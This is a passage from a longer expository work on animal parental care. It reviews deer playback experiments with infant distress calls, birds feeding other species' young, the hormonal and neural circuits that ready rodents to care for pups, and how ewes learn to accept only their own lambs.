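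Teichroeb, Riede and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental frequency is key to response of female deer to juvenile distress calls*, compared the distress calls of newborns from six hoofed species. The species were easiest to tell apart by fundamental frequency, the lowest frequency in a voice, which listeners hear as its pitch. Pitch rose and fell during a call in much the same way in all six. The team then played fawn calls to mothers, multiplying the pitch by 0.2 to 1.8 for mule deer and by 0.2 to 2.0 for white-tailed deer. Mothers of both species tolerated about the same relative change, from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 times the average pitch of their own species' fawns.

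Mule deer fawns have much higher voices, so the same relative tolerance covers a wider band of frequencies:

| Species | Average pitch of its fawns | 0.6 to 1.4 times that average | Range in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule deer | 964 Hz | about 580–1,350 Hz | about 400–1,400 Hz |
| White-tailed deer | 546 Hz | about 330–760 Hz | about 300–800 Hz |

The average mule deer fawn's call is pitched far above the range that white-tailed mothers respond to. The average white-tailed fawn's call is close to the lower edge of the mule deer's range, just outside it according to the rounded factors but comfortably inside it according to the later figures. Mule deer therefore seem less selective, although in relative terms they are about as selective as white-tailed deer.

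If deer respond to pitch, calls from infants of unrelated species should also attract them when the pitch is right. Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede, who had both worked on the earlier study, reported a test of this in 2014. They played distress calls to free-ranging mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers in Alberta, Canada. The calls came from infant marmots, sea lions, fur seals, domestic cats, silver-haired bats, humans and other mammals. The researchers left some calls unaltered and shifted the pitch of others, either by multiplying the fundamental frequency or by changing the playback speed.

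Mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers approached the loudspeaker if the pitch of the call was within the range for their own fawns, or if the researchers had shifted it into that range. They did not approach for predator sounds or for control sounds that had the right pitch but a different structure. The controls included a meadowlark's song for white-tailed deer and, for mule deer, a pure tone that matched a fawn's average pitch but lacked the higher frequencies of a natural voice. The sound therefore needed both the right pitch and the structure of an infant's cry.

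The scale for scoring mothers' reactions ran from retreat, through no response and intermittent or continual alertness, to approach. Approaches were scored by how near the mother came and whether she stayed within 10 metres for at least 10 seconds. Most of the statistical analyses of mule deer simplified this scale by counting only moderate and strong approaches as a response, which excluded alertness and approaches of less than 25 metres. Mothers started at least 50 metres from the loudspeaker, and sometimes more than 250, so a response usually meant a deliberate walk or run towards the sound.

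That analysis covered 100 trials with mule deer: 63 used the calls of other species, 32 used pitch-shifted fawn calls from the earlier study and 5 used natural fawn calls. The 63 trials covered at least eight species, some in both natural and shifted versions, so each type of call had only a handful of trials and its approach rate is very uncertain. Even if five out of five mothers approach a call, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern across species much better than it supports any claim about how deer respond to the calls of one species, such as a bat.

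### From approach to care

None of these mothers nursed or adopted anything. Approaching is only the first step towards care, and a mother may still reject what she finds once she is close enough to smell it. The deer also had little time to discover that the loudspeaker wasn't an infant, so their approach can't separate the cue hypothesis from the role hypothesis. A weaker form of the kin hypothesis also remains possible, because a mother who hears a cry 100 metres away may be unable to rule out that it is her own fawn's. Their approach does show that a mother can respond without first identifying the caller as kin, or even as a deer.

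Some animals that approach an infant's cries may be looking for prey. *Crocodile perception of distress in hominid baby cries* (2023) reports that Nile crocodiles also approach loudspeakers playing the cries of infant humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nile Crocodiles Recognize and React to the Sound of Crying Babies* presents this mainly as a predatory response, though some females may have approached for maternal reasons. Deer don't hunt seals or marmots, so care (or defence of an infant) is a more plausible explanation for their approach than for the crocodiles'.

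The strength of the crocodiles' response in that study depended mostly on features other than pitch, such as how rough and irregular the cry was. The zoo females, which heard tones modelled on the calls of their own species' young, did respond to pitch. The same species may use different features of a sound for different purposes.

Root-Gutteridge and colleagues ran a smaller version of the deer experiment with pet dogs. They hid a loudspeaker in a covered basket five metres from the dog and played the cries of puppies and two-month-old human babies. Puppies cry at about 950 Hz and babies at about 450 Hz, so they also played each kind of cry shifted to the other's pitch. On a scale from 0 (no reaction) to 4 (quickly approaching and investigating the basket), the dogs averaged 2.48 for cries at puppy pitch and 1.99 for cries at baby pitch. The caller's species made no detectable difference.

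The effect in dogs is modest, and it was not statistically significant for baby cries alone. Only 25 dogs gave usable results. The effect is still in the same direction as the one found in deer, and human judgements follow the same pattern. In *Adult human perception of distress in the cries of bonobo, chimpanzee and human infants* (2017), listeners consistently rated the relatively low-pitched calls of chimpanzee infants as less distressed.

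The dogs also reacted no more strongly to the cries of babies in pain from a vaccination than to those of babies who disliked being put in a bath. The two sets of cries did not differ in pitch, and most of these dogs had little experience of babies, so the result may not mean that dogs fail to respond to need. Female cats, by contrast, do adjust their response to how agitated a kitten sounds. A cry can carry information about need, but a listener of another species may not detect it.

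Several experiments have tested whether it matters whose infant is calling. Female rock hyraxes, which are small mammals that live in groups, reacted about equally to the screams of pups from their own group and from other groups but ignored the songs of males, according to an experiment cited in *The interaction between cortisol and testosterone predicts leadership within rock hyrax social groups*. Female crocodilians also responded alike to their own young and to unknown young in earlier work cited in *Spatial release from masking in crocodilians*. In *Sows' Responses to Piglets in Distress*, females producing milk responded most to distressed piglets, whether or not they were the mothers.

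By the time their pups are eight days old, female mice respond faster to calls from their own pups than to calls from others. *Mother–Young Bonding* reports that they took an average of 44 seconds to respond to their own pups and 93 seconds to respond to others. Relatedness or familiarity affected how quickly these females responded, though they also responded to unfamiliar pups.

### Why a trigger can be broad and narrow at once

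Deer will approach a crying seal but ignore a fawn whose voice is too high, because they respond to a few features of a sound and disregard the rest. Root-Gutteridge and colleagues use the term "rejection marker" for a feature that makes a listener ignore a call if it falls outside the accepted range. Pitch appears to be one for deer. A deer that rejects calls by pitch, regardless of species, will accept the call of any infant mammal whose pitch is within that range.

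Such a rule can be good enough because a mother loses much more by ignoring her own fawn than by responding to the wrong sound. Suppose the lost feeding time and added danger of going to look set a mother back by the equivalent of one-thousandth of a fawn, and that when the cry is her own fawn's, going saves its life one time in ten. She then gains on average by going whenever the chance that the fawn is hers exceeds 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1%. The numbers are invented, but with anything like them a mother should ignore only sounds that are very unlikely to come from her fawn.

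A mother deer can already rule out birdsong and predators by checking a call's pitch and general structure. Ruling out seals as well would not help her in Alberta, where deer never hear them, and any extra check might also rule out her own fawn. The range of pitch she accepts can't be very narrow either. If a growing fawn's voice drops as much as a young crocodile's, which falls by nearly a third, a mother that responded only to one exact pitch would stop responding to her own offspring within months.

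### Birds that feed the young of other species

Birds that feed another species' young are better evidence of care than deer that approach a loudspeaker, because bringing food takes more effort than walking over to look. But the bird evidence is weaker in that it consists almost entirely of chance observations. *Interspecific Feeding Among Birds* (Shy, 1982) collects 140 cases, in which birds of 65 species fed birds of 71 species. It excludes captive birds, the hosts of cuckoos and other brood parasites, and nests in which experimenters had swapped the young.

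In 32 of the cases, a nest held eggs of two species, and the parents fed whatever hatched. In another 36, the carer's nest was close to that of another species. Observers identified the calls of the young as important in only 15 cases, although calls probably played a part in many others. In one case, a fledgling tufted titmouse ran begging towards a red-bellied woodpecker, which fed it.

Shy thought begging rarely works on other species, because few feedings between species appear in the many detailed studies of nesting birds. She also recognised that people seldom report failed begging. One of her correspondents saw a young yellow warbler beg from a house sparrow, which pecked it.

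She used this rarity to argue that feeding other species is not just a by-product of a strong urge to feed young. If the urge were that strong, she reasoned, birds should readily feed strange chicks, but it is hard to get them to do so unless someone puts the chicks in their own nest. This argument works only against an urge that begging alone can trigger. If birds respond mainly to begging in or near their own nest, feeding other species can still be a by-product, and it should occur in mixed clutches and between close neighbours.

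Harmáčková (2021), in *Interspecific Feeding in Birds*, extended the list to the 186 cases mentioned earlier. She found that the behaviour mostly involves males attracted by loud calls from nearby nests of other species. It is hard to separate loudness from closeness in such records, since a bird passes a neighbouring nest often and hears it well. (Whether begging also explains why many birds help at nests of their own species is a separate and disputed question.)

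Shy noticed that when two species nest side by side, the brood that hatches first may attract adults from the other nest. A male eastern bluebird, for instance, fed nestling house wrens while his mate was still incubating. He later neglected his own chicks and even fought the wrens' parents to feed their young. The case resembles that of the male blackbird in Szczecin that fed five-day-old fieldfares while his own chicks were two days old. The fieldfares must have hatched about three days earlier, so he could have begun feeding them before his own chicks hatched. Nobody saw him start, but this would explain his choice without assuming that he mistook one nest for the other.

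One of Shy's cases shows that care can be poorly suited to the young that receive it. A pair of Arctic loons, which are diving birds, nested 10 metres from a spectacled eider, a kind of duck. A month later, the loons were feeding five eider ducklings. Eider ducklings can feed themselves from the day they hatch, so the loons were giving them care that loon chicks need but eider ducklings normally don't. The role hypothesis doesn't easily explain this, unless the ducklings had come to depend on the loons.

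Some young birds are much better than others at getting food from strangers. Great spotted cuckoos grow up in magpie nests. In *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults than Their Foster Parents*, magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the recorded feedings of cuckoo fledglings. Adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them, and the study attributes the cuckoos' success partly to unusually vigorous begging. It also cites an experiment in which barn swallows raised nestlings of three species but, after the young left the nest, kept feeding only the brown-headed cowbirds, which are brood parasites like the cuckoos. Ordinary begging may be enough inside a nest, but young birds seem to need something more to get food from strangers outside it.

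### The cardinal and the goldfish

In the best-known case of a bird responding to another species' mouth, a northern cardinal fed goldfish. Erickson (2017), in *cardinal feeding goldfish redux*, traces the story to a photograph by Paul Lemmons of Shelby, North Carolina, which appeared in a National Geographic book in 1964 and later in Joel Carl Welty's textbook *The Life of Birds*. According to the 1964 caption, the cardinal came to a garden pool for days, landed on the fence and chirped. Seven goldfish gathered, and he flew down and fed them. Welty adds that he gave them worms.

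At least two cardinals have fed goldfish. Bittel (2017), in *Bird Filmed Feeding Goldfish*, describes a video posted in 2010 of one that reportedly visited a pond up to six times a day to feed the fish. Christina Riehl, a biologist at Princeton, told him that a goldfish's open mouth at the surface may be close enough in size and shape to a nestling's to trigger feeding. She would not expect the same of swans or ducks, whose young leave the nest soon after hatching and don't need a parent to put food in their mouths. A waterfowl specialist who saw videos that seem to show swans feeding goldfish thought the birds were probably just dipping their own food in the water.

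Riehl called her explanation a guess, and nobody has tested it. Both the 1964 caption and Welty suggest that the North Carolina cardinal had lost his brood, but neither gives any evidence. Welty also supposed that people had been feeding the goldfish, which would explain why they came to the edge with their mouths open. An open mouth could have triggered the first feeding, but it can't have triggered each later visit, because the bird arrived and chirped before the fish had gathered. By then he had presumably learned where to find them, as a parent learns the way to its nest.

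The cardinal fed the goldfish for days even though they were not dependent young, which favours the cue hypothesis over the role hypothesis. But the goldfish also swallowed the food and came back for more, as hungry chicks do, so their behaviour gave him no sign that they could manage without him. A stricter test would use a mouth that gapes but never swallows.

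## How hormones, brain circuits and experience make an animal ready to care

A newborn mouse outside its nest makes the same calls and smells the same whoever finds it, but a mother usually carries it back, an inexperienced virgin female may leave it, and a virgin male may kill it. In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave pups to virgin male mice. About 39% of the males attacked the pups and 56% ignored them. The team then housed the males with females until three days after a litter was born. Six hours after removing the mother and her litter, they gave each male three unfamiliar pups from other parents. All the new fathers carried pups to the nest.

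Infant cues may steer care, but only in an animal that is ready to give it. Most of what biologists know about this readiness comes from studies of laboratory rats and mice.

### What pregnancy and birth change

A female rat that has just given birth cares for her pups as soon as they emerge. A virgin kept continuously with pups takes six or seven days on average to start, according to *Hormonal induction of maternal behavior in the ovariectomized nulliparous rat* (Moltz, Lubin and colleagues, 1970). Moltz and colleagues removed the ovaries of virgin rats and gave them progesterone, oestrogen and prolactin in a sequence that imitated late pregnancy and early nursing. This treatment shortened the delay substantially, according to a thesis by Miceli.

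The order in which hormones act affects maternal behaviour. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes experiments in which oestradiol, the main oestrogen, shortened the time that rats without ovaries took to retrieve pups. A lower dose was enough if the rats had first received progesterone for 4–10 days. In mice, oestradiol brings on maternal behaviour within hours if it follows the withdrawal of progesterone. Female mice already respond to pups as mothers do by late pregnancy, which means that much of the change happens before they give birth.

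These hormones act partly on the medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus, near the base of the brain. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023) reports that cells with receptors for both oestradiol and progesterone are most concentrated there. If researchers delete either receptor from one type of preoptic cell, pregnancy no longer increases care. Jamieson and Kohl explain that oestradiol makes these cells quieter at rest but easier to excite, while progesterone makes them grow new connections. Fewer of the cells are then active, but they respond more strongly and selectively to pups.

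Birth also brings a surge of oxytocin, a hormone that drives contractions and the release of milk. Caesarean delivery delays pup retrieval, and giving oxytocin partly reverses the delay. Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024), in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell*, report that mouse mothers without oxytocin receptors abandon their first litters, probably because they never come to find pups attractive instead of aversive. But losing oxytocin has little effect once a mouse has begun to care for pups.

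A female can produce milk without being ready to care for young, although the two usually go together. In mice, deleting the prolactin receptor from the preoptic area abolishes maternal care without stopping milk production.

### Opposing circuits for care and attack

Damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without obvious harm to their movement or senses. Jamieson and Kohl cite similar results in mice, marmosets and sheep. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) examined which preoptic cells became active when mice looked after pups. Cells containing galanin, a small signalling molecule, made up 38% of the active cells in virgin females, 44% in mothers and 33% in fathers.

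Wu and colleagues then injected a virus that produced a toxin only in galanin cells, killing on average about 60% of those in the preoptic area. Virgin females that lost more than half of these cells largely stopped caring for pups, and many attacked the pups. Three weeks after mating, 2 of 14 males with similar losses behaved paternally, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that received the same injection but lacked the genetic modification the virus needs to make the toxin. Killing a comparable share of another type of preoptic cell in males did not change their parenting.

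They also activated galanin cells by making them sensitive to light and switching on a light in the brain whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. The six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 with it off. With the light on they groomed the pups but showed no other parental behaviour. Fathers also groomed more with the light on, but they spent less time crouching over the pups to keep them warm. Galanin cells are therefore necessary for much of parental care, but activating them artificially does not produce all of it.

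Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, showed that different groups of galanin cells affect different parts of care. Stimulating the pathway from some of these cells to a midbrain region involved in movement made both sexes groom pups more and virgin males attack them less. Stimulating a pathway to a reward region had neither effect, but it made mice climb over a barrier more often to reach pups, though virgin males that climbed over still attacked them.

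An animal can therefore have an urge to reach an infant without any tendency to look after it. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the deer's approach to loudspeakers playing the cries of other species as evidence of care.

Jamieson and Kohl describe another group of cells, in a region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, that drives attacks on pups in both male and female mice. This group and a group in the preoptic area inhibit each other, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them. A fairly small change in either group could therefore turn an animal that attacks pups into one that retrieves them.

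In Wu and colleagues' experiment, mothers and fathers that lost most of their galanin cells stopped caring for pups but did not attack them, so something else must also suppress attack in mice that have mated.

### How male mice become fathers

Wu and colleagues gave pups to male mice at various times after mating. The males still attacked the pups at 1–2 and 10–12 days. At 17–20 days, just before their own litters were due, none attacked and half behaved paternally. By 25–27 days, all of them behaved paternally.

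A male on this timetable stops attacking pups when his own are about to be born, so he can favour his offspring without recognising them, like the glassfrogs that adopted strange eggs while guarding their own. The fathers that retrieved strangers' pups in the study by Li and colleagues may have been following the same rule in an artificial situation.

Attacks also depend on infant cues. Male mice detect some of these with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that picks up chemicals mainly on contact. In Wu and colleagues' tests, virgin males with a genetic defect that disables this organ attacked pups much less often, and many cared for them. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) cites evidence that virgin males attack only when they detect both a pup's shape and its chemical signals. Their attacks therefore don't result from a failure to recognize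 pups.

Li and colleagues identified one change that may reverse males' response to pups. Certain preoptic cells in fathers contain more of a protein called Trpc5, which makes the cells easier to excite. When the team deleted Trpc5 from those cells, about half of the fathers had trouble retrieving pups. When they increased it in virgin males, the males retrieved and groomed pups, crouched over them and built nests.

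It is less clear what raises the level of this protein in a natural father. Prolactin is one candidate for the wider change, because it excited 11 of 13 galanin cells from virgin males in *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (2020). But Li and colleagues cite evidence that mouse fathers, unlike mothers, have no more prolactin than virgins, even though they need working prolactin receptors to care normally.

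### Care without pregnancy or mating

Jay Rosenblatt showed in 1967 that virgin rats can begin to care for pups simply by living with them. To induce this change, called sensitisation, researchers keep foster pups with a virgin around the clock, replacing them each day, until she starts to behave maternally. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* (2025) reports that this usually takes about 6–8 days, with a range of 2–11. Rats can also become maternal in this way after their ovaries or pituitary glands are removed, so sensitisation does not require hormones from either.

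Male and juvenile rats respond to pups too. According to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, which reviews the rodent work, adult males take about seven days to respond, but 20-day-old females take only one. Adult virgins avoid pups at first, and getting over this seems to account for much of the delay. Juveniles may have less avoidance to overcome.

Most of these experiments used pups 2–10 days old. Non-mothers given newborn rats often kill and eat them, so the classic results are better evidence of how rats overcome avoidance than of how they overcome a tendency to attack. Exposure also doesn't always induce care. In the 2025 experiment, virgins that had lived with pups since the pups' birth still didn't retrieve them 8–9 days later. This may be because those pups were growing up, whereas Rosenblatt's method supplies young ones every day.

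Virgin female mice retrieve pups faster with experience. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, they took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third. Biological mothers took 67 seconds on the first day. *Wired for motherhood* reports that virgins that had shared a cage with a mother and her litter from the pups' birth were as quick as mothers in their first test.

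Virgin mice that retrieve pups as quickly as mothers in an easy test may still be less ready to care for them. In *Wired for motherhood*, mothers retrieved pups from behind a 10-centimetre-high wire-mesh barrier sooner than virgins that had helped to look after the litter. Virgins also did not develop the aggression with which mothers defend their young against intruders. On this evidence, an adopter that has never been pregnant may carry and groom an infant as a mother would but take fewer risks to reach or protect it.

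Experience can make care harder to disrupt. Jamieson and Kohl report that hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups by inhibiting cells in the preoptic area. Food deprivation does not make virgins attack pups if they are already used to caring for them.

### Oxytocin and the sound of a pup

Mother mice find stray pups partly by the pups' ultrasonic calls. In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015) took virgin females that did not yet retrieve pups and housed them with a mother and her litter. Within 12 hours, 20 of 36 virgins injected with oxytocin had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of 27 injected with salt solution. Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during tests. After six days, 9 of 19 given oxytocin had retrieved pups, compared with 2 of 16 that did not receive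 it.

The effect depends partly on the left auditory cortex, which processes sound. When the researchers temporarily silenced it with a drug, experienced females retrieved 49% of pups instead of 97%. Silencing the right side reduced the figure from 100% to 87.5%, not a significant change, but they tested only five animals. When they delivered oxytocin to the left side in inexperienced virgins, 12 of 16 retrieved pups within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 given salt solution.

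In recordings from single brain cells, pup calls produced stronger and more precisely timed responses in mothers and experienced virgins than in inexperienced ones, though all three responded about equally to plain tones. Blocking oxytocin in the left auditory cortex of experienced females didn't significantly reduce pup retrieval. Oxytocin therefore seems to help a female learn what the call means, after which she can respond without it.

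Experience can also broaden the range of calls that a female responds to. The medical centre NYU Langone describes an experiment in which inexperienced female mice responded to only a narrow range of pup cries, but recognised more variations after living with an experienced carer. In mice, at least, individuals differ in which infant cues they respond to, and the same individual can change within days, whereas the range of pitch that deer respond to looked fixed for each species.

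### Learning by watching a mother

Mothers sometimes involve other females in care. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed virgin mice living with a mother and her litter for days at a time. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often herded her back. Virgins that were herded more on the first day were more likely to retrieve pups by the end of that day. This correlation alone doesn't show that herding made them more likely to retrieve, but virgins housed with a mother and pups began retrieving earlier than those housed with only pups.

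To test the effect of watching, Carcea and colleagues let virgins that lived apart from the mother watch her retrieve pups 40 times over four days. They tested the virgins with pups about half an hour after each day's session.

| Conditions during the demonstrations | Virgins that began retrieving |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
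| Transparent barrier, virgins without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

Clearly, seeing the mother helped. The last row is weaker evidence that oxytocin mattered, because a difference at least as large as that between 3 of 10 and 12 of 19 would occur by chance about one time in eight. In a better test, Carcea and colleagues blocked oxytocin in the left auditory cortex before normal virgins watched through a transparent barrier. Only 2 of 10 learned to retrieve pups, compared with 7 of 9 that received salt solution.

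What the virgins learned is uncertain. Jamieson and Kohl cite a preprint in which female mice became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that were not caring for pups. If that result holds up, watching another mouse may increase readiness to care through general social arousal, without teaching the observer how to look after a pup.

### Young of other species, and things that aren't young

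Rat mothers respond to a combination of cues. Beach and Jaynes (1956), in *Studies of Maternal Retrieving in Rats III*, observed 26 nursing rats, some of which had lost their sight, smell or feeling in the snout. They offered the mothers pups sprayed with lavender oil, coated with petroleum jelly, killed and chilled, or sealed in glass vials. They also offered young mice, young rabbits and pieces of fresh meat the size of a newborn rat. They concluded that sight, chemical cues, touch and warmth all make a rat more likely to retrieve a pup, and that no single sense is indispensable.

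If no one cue is essential, a young animal of another species would be more likely to receive care. A warm, moving baby mouse can smell somewhat wrong to a rat and still have enough of the right features, while a cold object of the right size has fewer of them. Jamieson and Kohl similarly report that mothers cope well after losing one sense but do much worse after losing two or more.

Brain recordings also suggest that a partial imitation of a pup doesn't engage the whole circuit. In Li and colleagues' study, the preoptic cells that responded strongly when fathers approached and retrieved pups did not respond significantly to ordinary objects or a fake pup. They did respond to unfamiliar adult mice, so they are not specialised for pups. Jamieson and Kohl describe a preoptic pathway in female mice that responds to live pups and their odour but not to pup-like objects or recorded calls. Yet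 recorded calls alone do attract mother mice, according to *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (2026).

A lookalike can therefore prompt an animal to approach while at least one pathway involved in care stays inactive. This is compatible with the role hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the brain detects need, because a fake pup without a pup's odour, warmth or movement also lacks many ordinary infant cues.

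Mothers can go beyond a brief response to live young of another species and nurse and rear them. Wuensch (1992) studied the scent preferences of house mice reared by mothers of another species. *Effect of early experience on neuronal and behavioral responses* describes an experiment in which researchers moved pups between closely related kinds of mice when the pups were between two and about five and a half days old, then tested the males as adults. Pups of that age depend on milk, so the foster mothers must have nursed them. Both experiments concerned the later behaviour of the young, so they show that cross-species nursing can succeed but do not measure how often foster mothers refuse.

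Having recently given birth may also make an animal care more for the young of another species. Experimenters housed mouse mothers and their litters with female rats whose nipples had been removed, so the rats could interact with the young mice but not nurse them. Observers rated rats that had just given birth as more maternal towards the mice than rats that had not. The hormonal changes that prepare a rat to care for her own litter evidently don't make her respond only to rats.

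### Relatedness in the laboratory

In *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, ten mouse mothers with foster pups took longer to retrieve the first pup, licked the pups less and spent more time away from the nest than nine mothers with their own pups. All the mice came from the same inbred strain, whose members are almost genetically identical, so a foster pup was about as closely related to the mother as her own pups were. Genetic relatedness therefore can't explain the difference, and the finding doesn't support the kin hypothesis. Possible explanations include smell, familiarity and the disturbance of the transfer.

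The difference does not appear in every experiment. In the comparison of virgins with mothers described earlier, the seven foster mothers retrieved pups as quickly as the six biological mothers, but the groups were small and retrieval speed is only one part of care.

Inbreeding also weakens some evidence against the kin hypothesis. If the unfamiliar pups that Li and colleagues gave to fathers came from the fathers' own strain, they were genetically related to the fathers even though they were not their offspring. Fostering between species avoids this problem because no foster mother is closely related to a pup of another species.

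### Why some adopters have recently given birth and others have not

The rodent findings help explain why many adopters have young of their own, like the bottlenose dolphin and the Gir lioness, or have recently lost them. Pregnancy and birth have already prepared such a female to respond to infants. If her young die, some of the changes in her brain probably last for a while. She may also still have milk, which an adopted infant would not have to share with her own offspring.

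But part of the pattern may reflect how common motherhood is. If 70% of the adult females in a population were pregnant, nursing or recently bereaved, about 70% of adopters would be too, even if those states didn't make adoption more likely. To show an effect in the wild, researchers would need the same information about females that met an orphan and refused it, which the published cases lack.

Adopters that haven't recently given birth could become ready to care in other ways, such as through false pregnancy or long exposure to an infant. Terkel reported in 1974 that female rats became responsive to pups within 48 hours of a false pregnancy ending. Virgin mice often start caring for pups after a few days of exposure to them, and virgin rats after a week or so. Exposure could also explain the second capuchin to carry the adopted marmoset. She probably had no milk, but she had lived in the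 same group as the infant for about four months while another female looked after it. Capuchins may be much less wary of infants to begin with, though, and nobody has tested whether they need such exposure.

Sensitisation may also help to explain why persistent young get adopted. The presumed melon-headed whale kept returning to the dolphin that adopted him. If dolphins resemble rats in this respect, a calf that stays close for days may change how the adult responds to it, provided the adult tolerates it for long enough.

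These circuits can start care without detecting kinship. Hormones prepare a mother to care when her own young are due, and exposure to infants prepares animals that live near them. In many species, those nearby infants are often relatives, so both mechanisms can direct care mostly to kin. Where strange young often mingle with a mother's own, these mechanisms may not be selective enough, and some mothers, such as ewes, also learn the smell of their own newborn and then refuse to nurse others.

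## How learned recognition narrows care

A ewe giving birth will probably accept almost any newborn lamb, but a few hours later she will reject even a hungry orphan.

### How a ewe comes to accept only her own lamb

Ewes avoid the smell of amniotic fluid throughout pregnancy but become strongly attracted to it around the time they give birth. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*, describe an experiment in which ewes at this stage preferred a model lamb smeared with the fluid to the same model without it. Poindron, Otal and colleagues (2010), in *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness*, report that ewes are attracted to fluid from any sheep, not just their own lamb's, but not to fluid from other species.

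Giving birth helps cause this attraction. As the lamb stretches the ewe's cervix and vagina, her brain releases oxytocin. Lévy, Kendrick and colleagues (1992) gave inexperienced ewes epidural anaesthesia, which blocks this release. Only 2 of the 17 ewes then given salt solution in the brain behaved maternally, compared with 10 of the 20 given oxytocin. Oxytocin also made the ewes more attracted to amniotic fluid. Half of the ewes given oxytocin still didn't become maternal, so either the injections were a poor substitute for natural release or birth has other effects that matter.

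Like the hormones that prepare rats and mice for motherhood, this makes a ewe ready to care for newborn lambs in general. It also opens a sensitive period, when she readily learns to recognise a particular lamb as she licks it. Keller, Meurisse and colleagues (2003), in *Maternal experience influences the establishment of visual/auditory, but not olfactory recognition*, found that 33 of 51 ewes accepted only their own lamb at the udder 30 minutes after birth. By four hours, at least 80% of ewes normally do. Poindron and colleagues say that about 30% of the ewes in the 2003 study were selective as soon as the lamb was born, perhaps because they had already licked amniotic fluid off the ground after their waters broke.

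Ewes take longer to recognise their lamb from a distance, by sight and sound, than by smell. In the 2003 study, ewes that had lambed several times preferred their own lamb after 6 hours, but first-time mothers did so only after 24 hours. Experience did not affect how quickly ewes learned their lamb's smell.

Ewes that can't smell nurse strange lambs as readily as their own. Keller and Lévy describe this result in experiments where researchers destroyed the ewes' nasal lining with zinc sulphate or cut their olfactory nerves. Goats respond in the same way. First-time ewes that can't smell also lick their lambs less, so smell contributes to care as well as restricting it to a ewe's own lambs.

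Ewes can care for their own lambs without learning to reject others. Two parts of the amygdala, a brain region that receives information about smells, seem necessary for learning the lamb's identity. When researchers numbed either part during the first eight hours after birth, ewes cared for their lambs normally but also let strange lambs suckle. Blocking noradrenaline, a signalling chemical, in the olfactory bulb also reduced the number of ewes that could remember their lamb's smell, but did not disrupt their care for it.

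Biologists disagree about which part of the nose mothers mainly use to recognise their young. Mota-Rojas, Marcet-Rius and colleagues (2021), in *Allonursing in Wild and Farm Animals*, say it is the vomeronasal organ. Keller and Lévy make a better case for the ordinary sense of smell, at least in sheep, because ewes still accept only their own lambs after the vomeronasal nerves are cut. Ewes also bond with a lamb they can smell but not touch, whereas the vomeronasal organ works mainly by contact.

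### What fostering reveals about the cue

Farmers often need a ewe to adopt an orphan, and their methods amount to a long series of experiments on recognition. The traditional one is to skin a ewe's dead lamb and drape the skin over the orphan. Alexander, Stevens and Bradley (1987), in *Fostering in sheep*, compared it with two alternatives, using ewes whose lambs had died 30 minutes after birth:

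| What the foster lamb wore | Ewes that accepted it |
|---|---|
| The dead lamb's skin | 100% |
| Neatsfoot oil, also smeared on the dead lamb | 91% |
| A hessian coat that the dead lamb had worn | 73% |
| Nothing (control) | 36% |

There were only 11 ewes in each of the three treatment groups, and the differences between those groups were not statistically significant.

Neatsfoot oil comes from the feet and shins of cattle, so it carries no information about kinship between sheep. The ewes had spent 2–18 hours with the oiled body of their own lamb, so they may have learned the oil as part of its smell, or the oil may have hidden the foster lamb's smell. Some farmers rely on masking alone. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* describes "wet grafting", in which they dip the orphan in salt water or a similar solution to remove its smell. Giving oiled foster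 lambs to ewes whose own lambs had never been oiled could separate the two explanations.

The natural smell is harder to imitate. Chemists have identified 133 volatile compounds in the wool of one breed of lamb, in proportions that are very similar in twins but differ between unrelated lambs. Keller and Lévy report that researchers made synthetic copies of the scents of ewes' own lambs and sprayed them on jackets worn by strange lambs, but the ewes still rejected the strange lambs. Either the mixtures lacked something important or the strange lambs' own smell came through. The similarity between twins suggests that smell is usually a guide to kinship, though it may also come from sharing a womb.

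Other methods make use of the sensitive period. Farmers rub an orphan with the birth fluids of a ewe's newborn lamb. This works best before she has licked her own lamb, according to NADIS's *Lambing Part 6 Fostering, Docking and Castration*. Farmers can also stimulate her birth canal by hand to imitate birth. eXtension's *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids* recommends this within about 24–26 hours of lambing, which is long after most ewes have become selective. A ewe that has already bonded can therefore become receptive again if her body receives signals of another birth.

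Prolonged contact can work even without those signals. In Alexander (1985), *Fostering in sheep. IV. Use of restraint*, ewes with a single lamb were held by the neck in pens for up to 12 days with a second lamb that was not theirs. Acceptance of the extra lamb ranged from 69% among Merinos to 81% among Dorsets. The ewes that accepted it still rejected all other strange lambs, so they had not become more tolerant of lambs in general.

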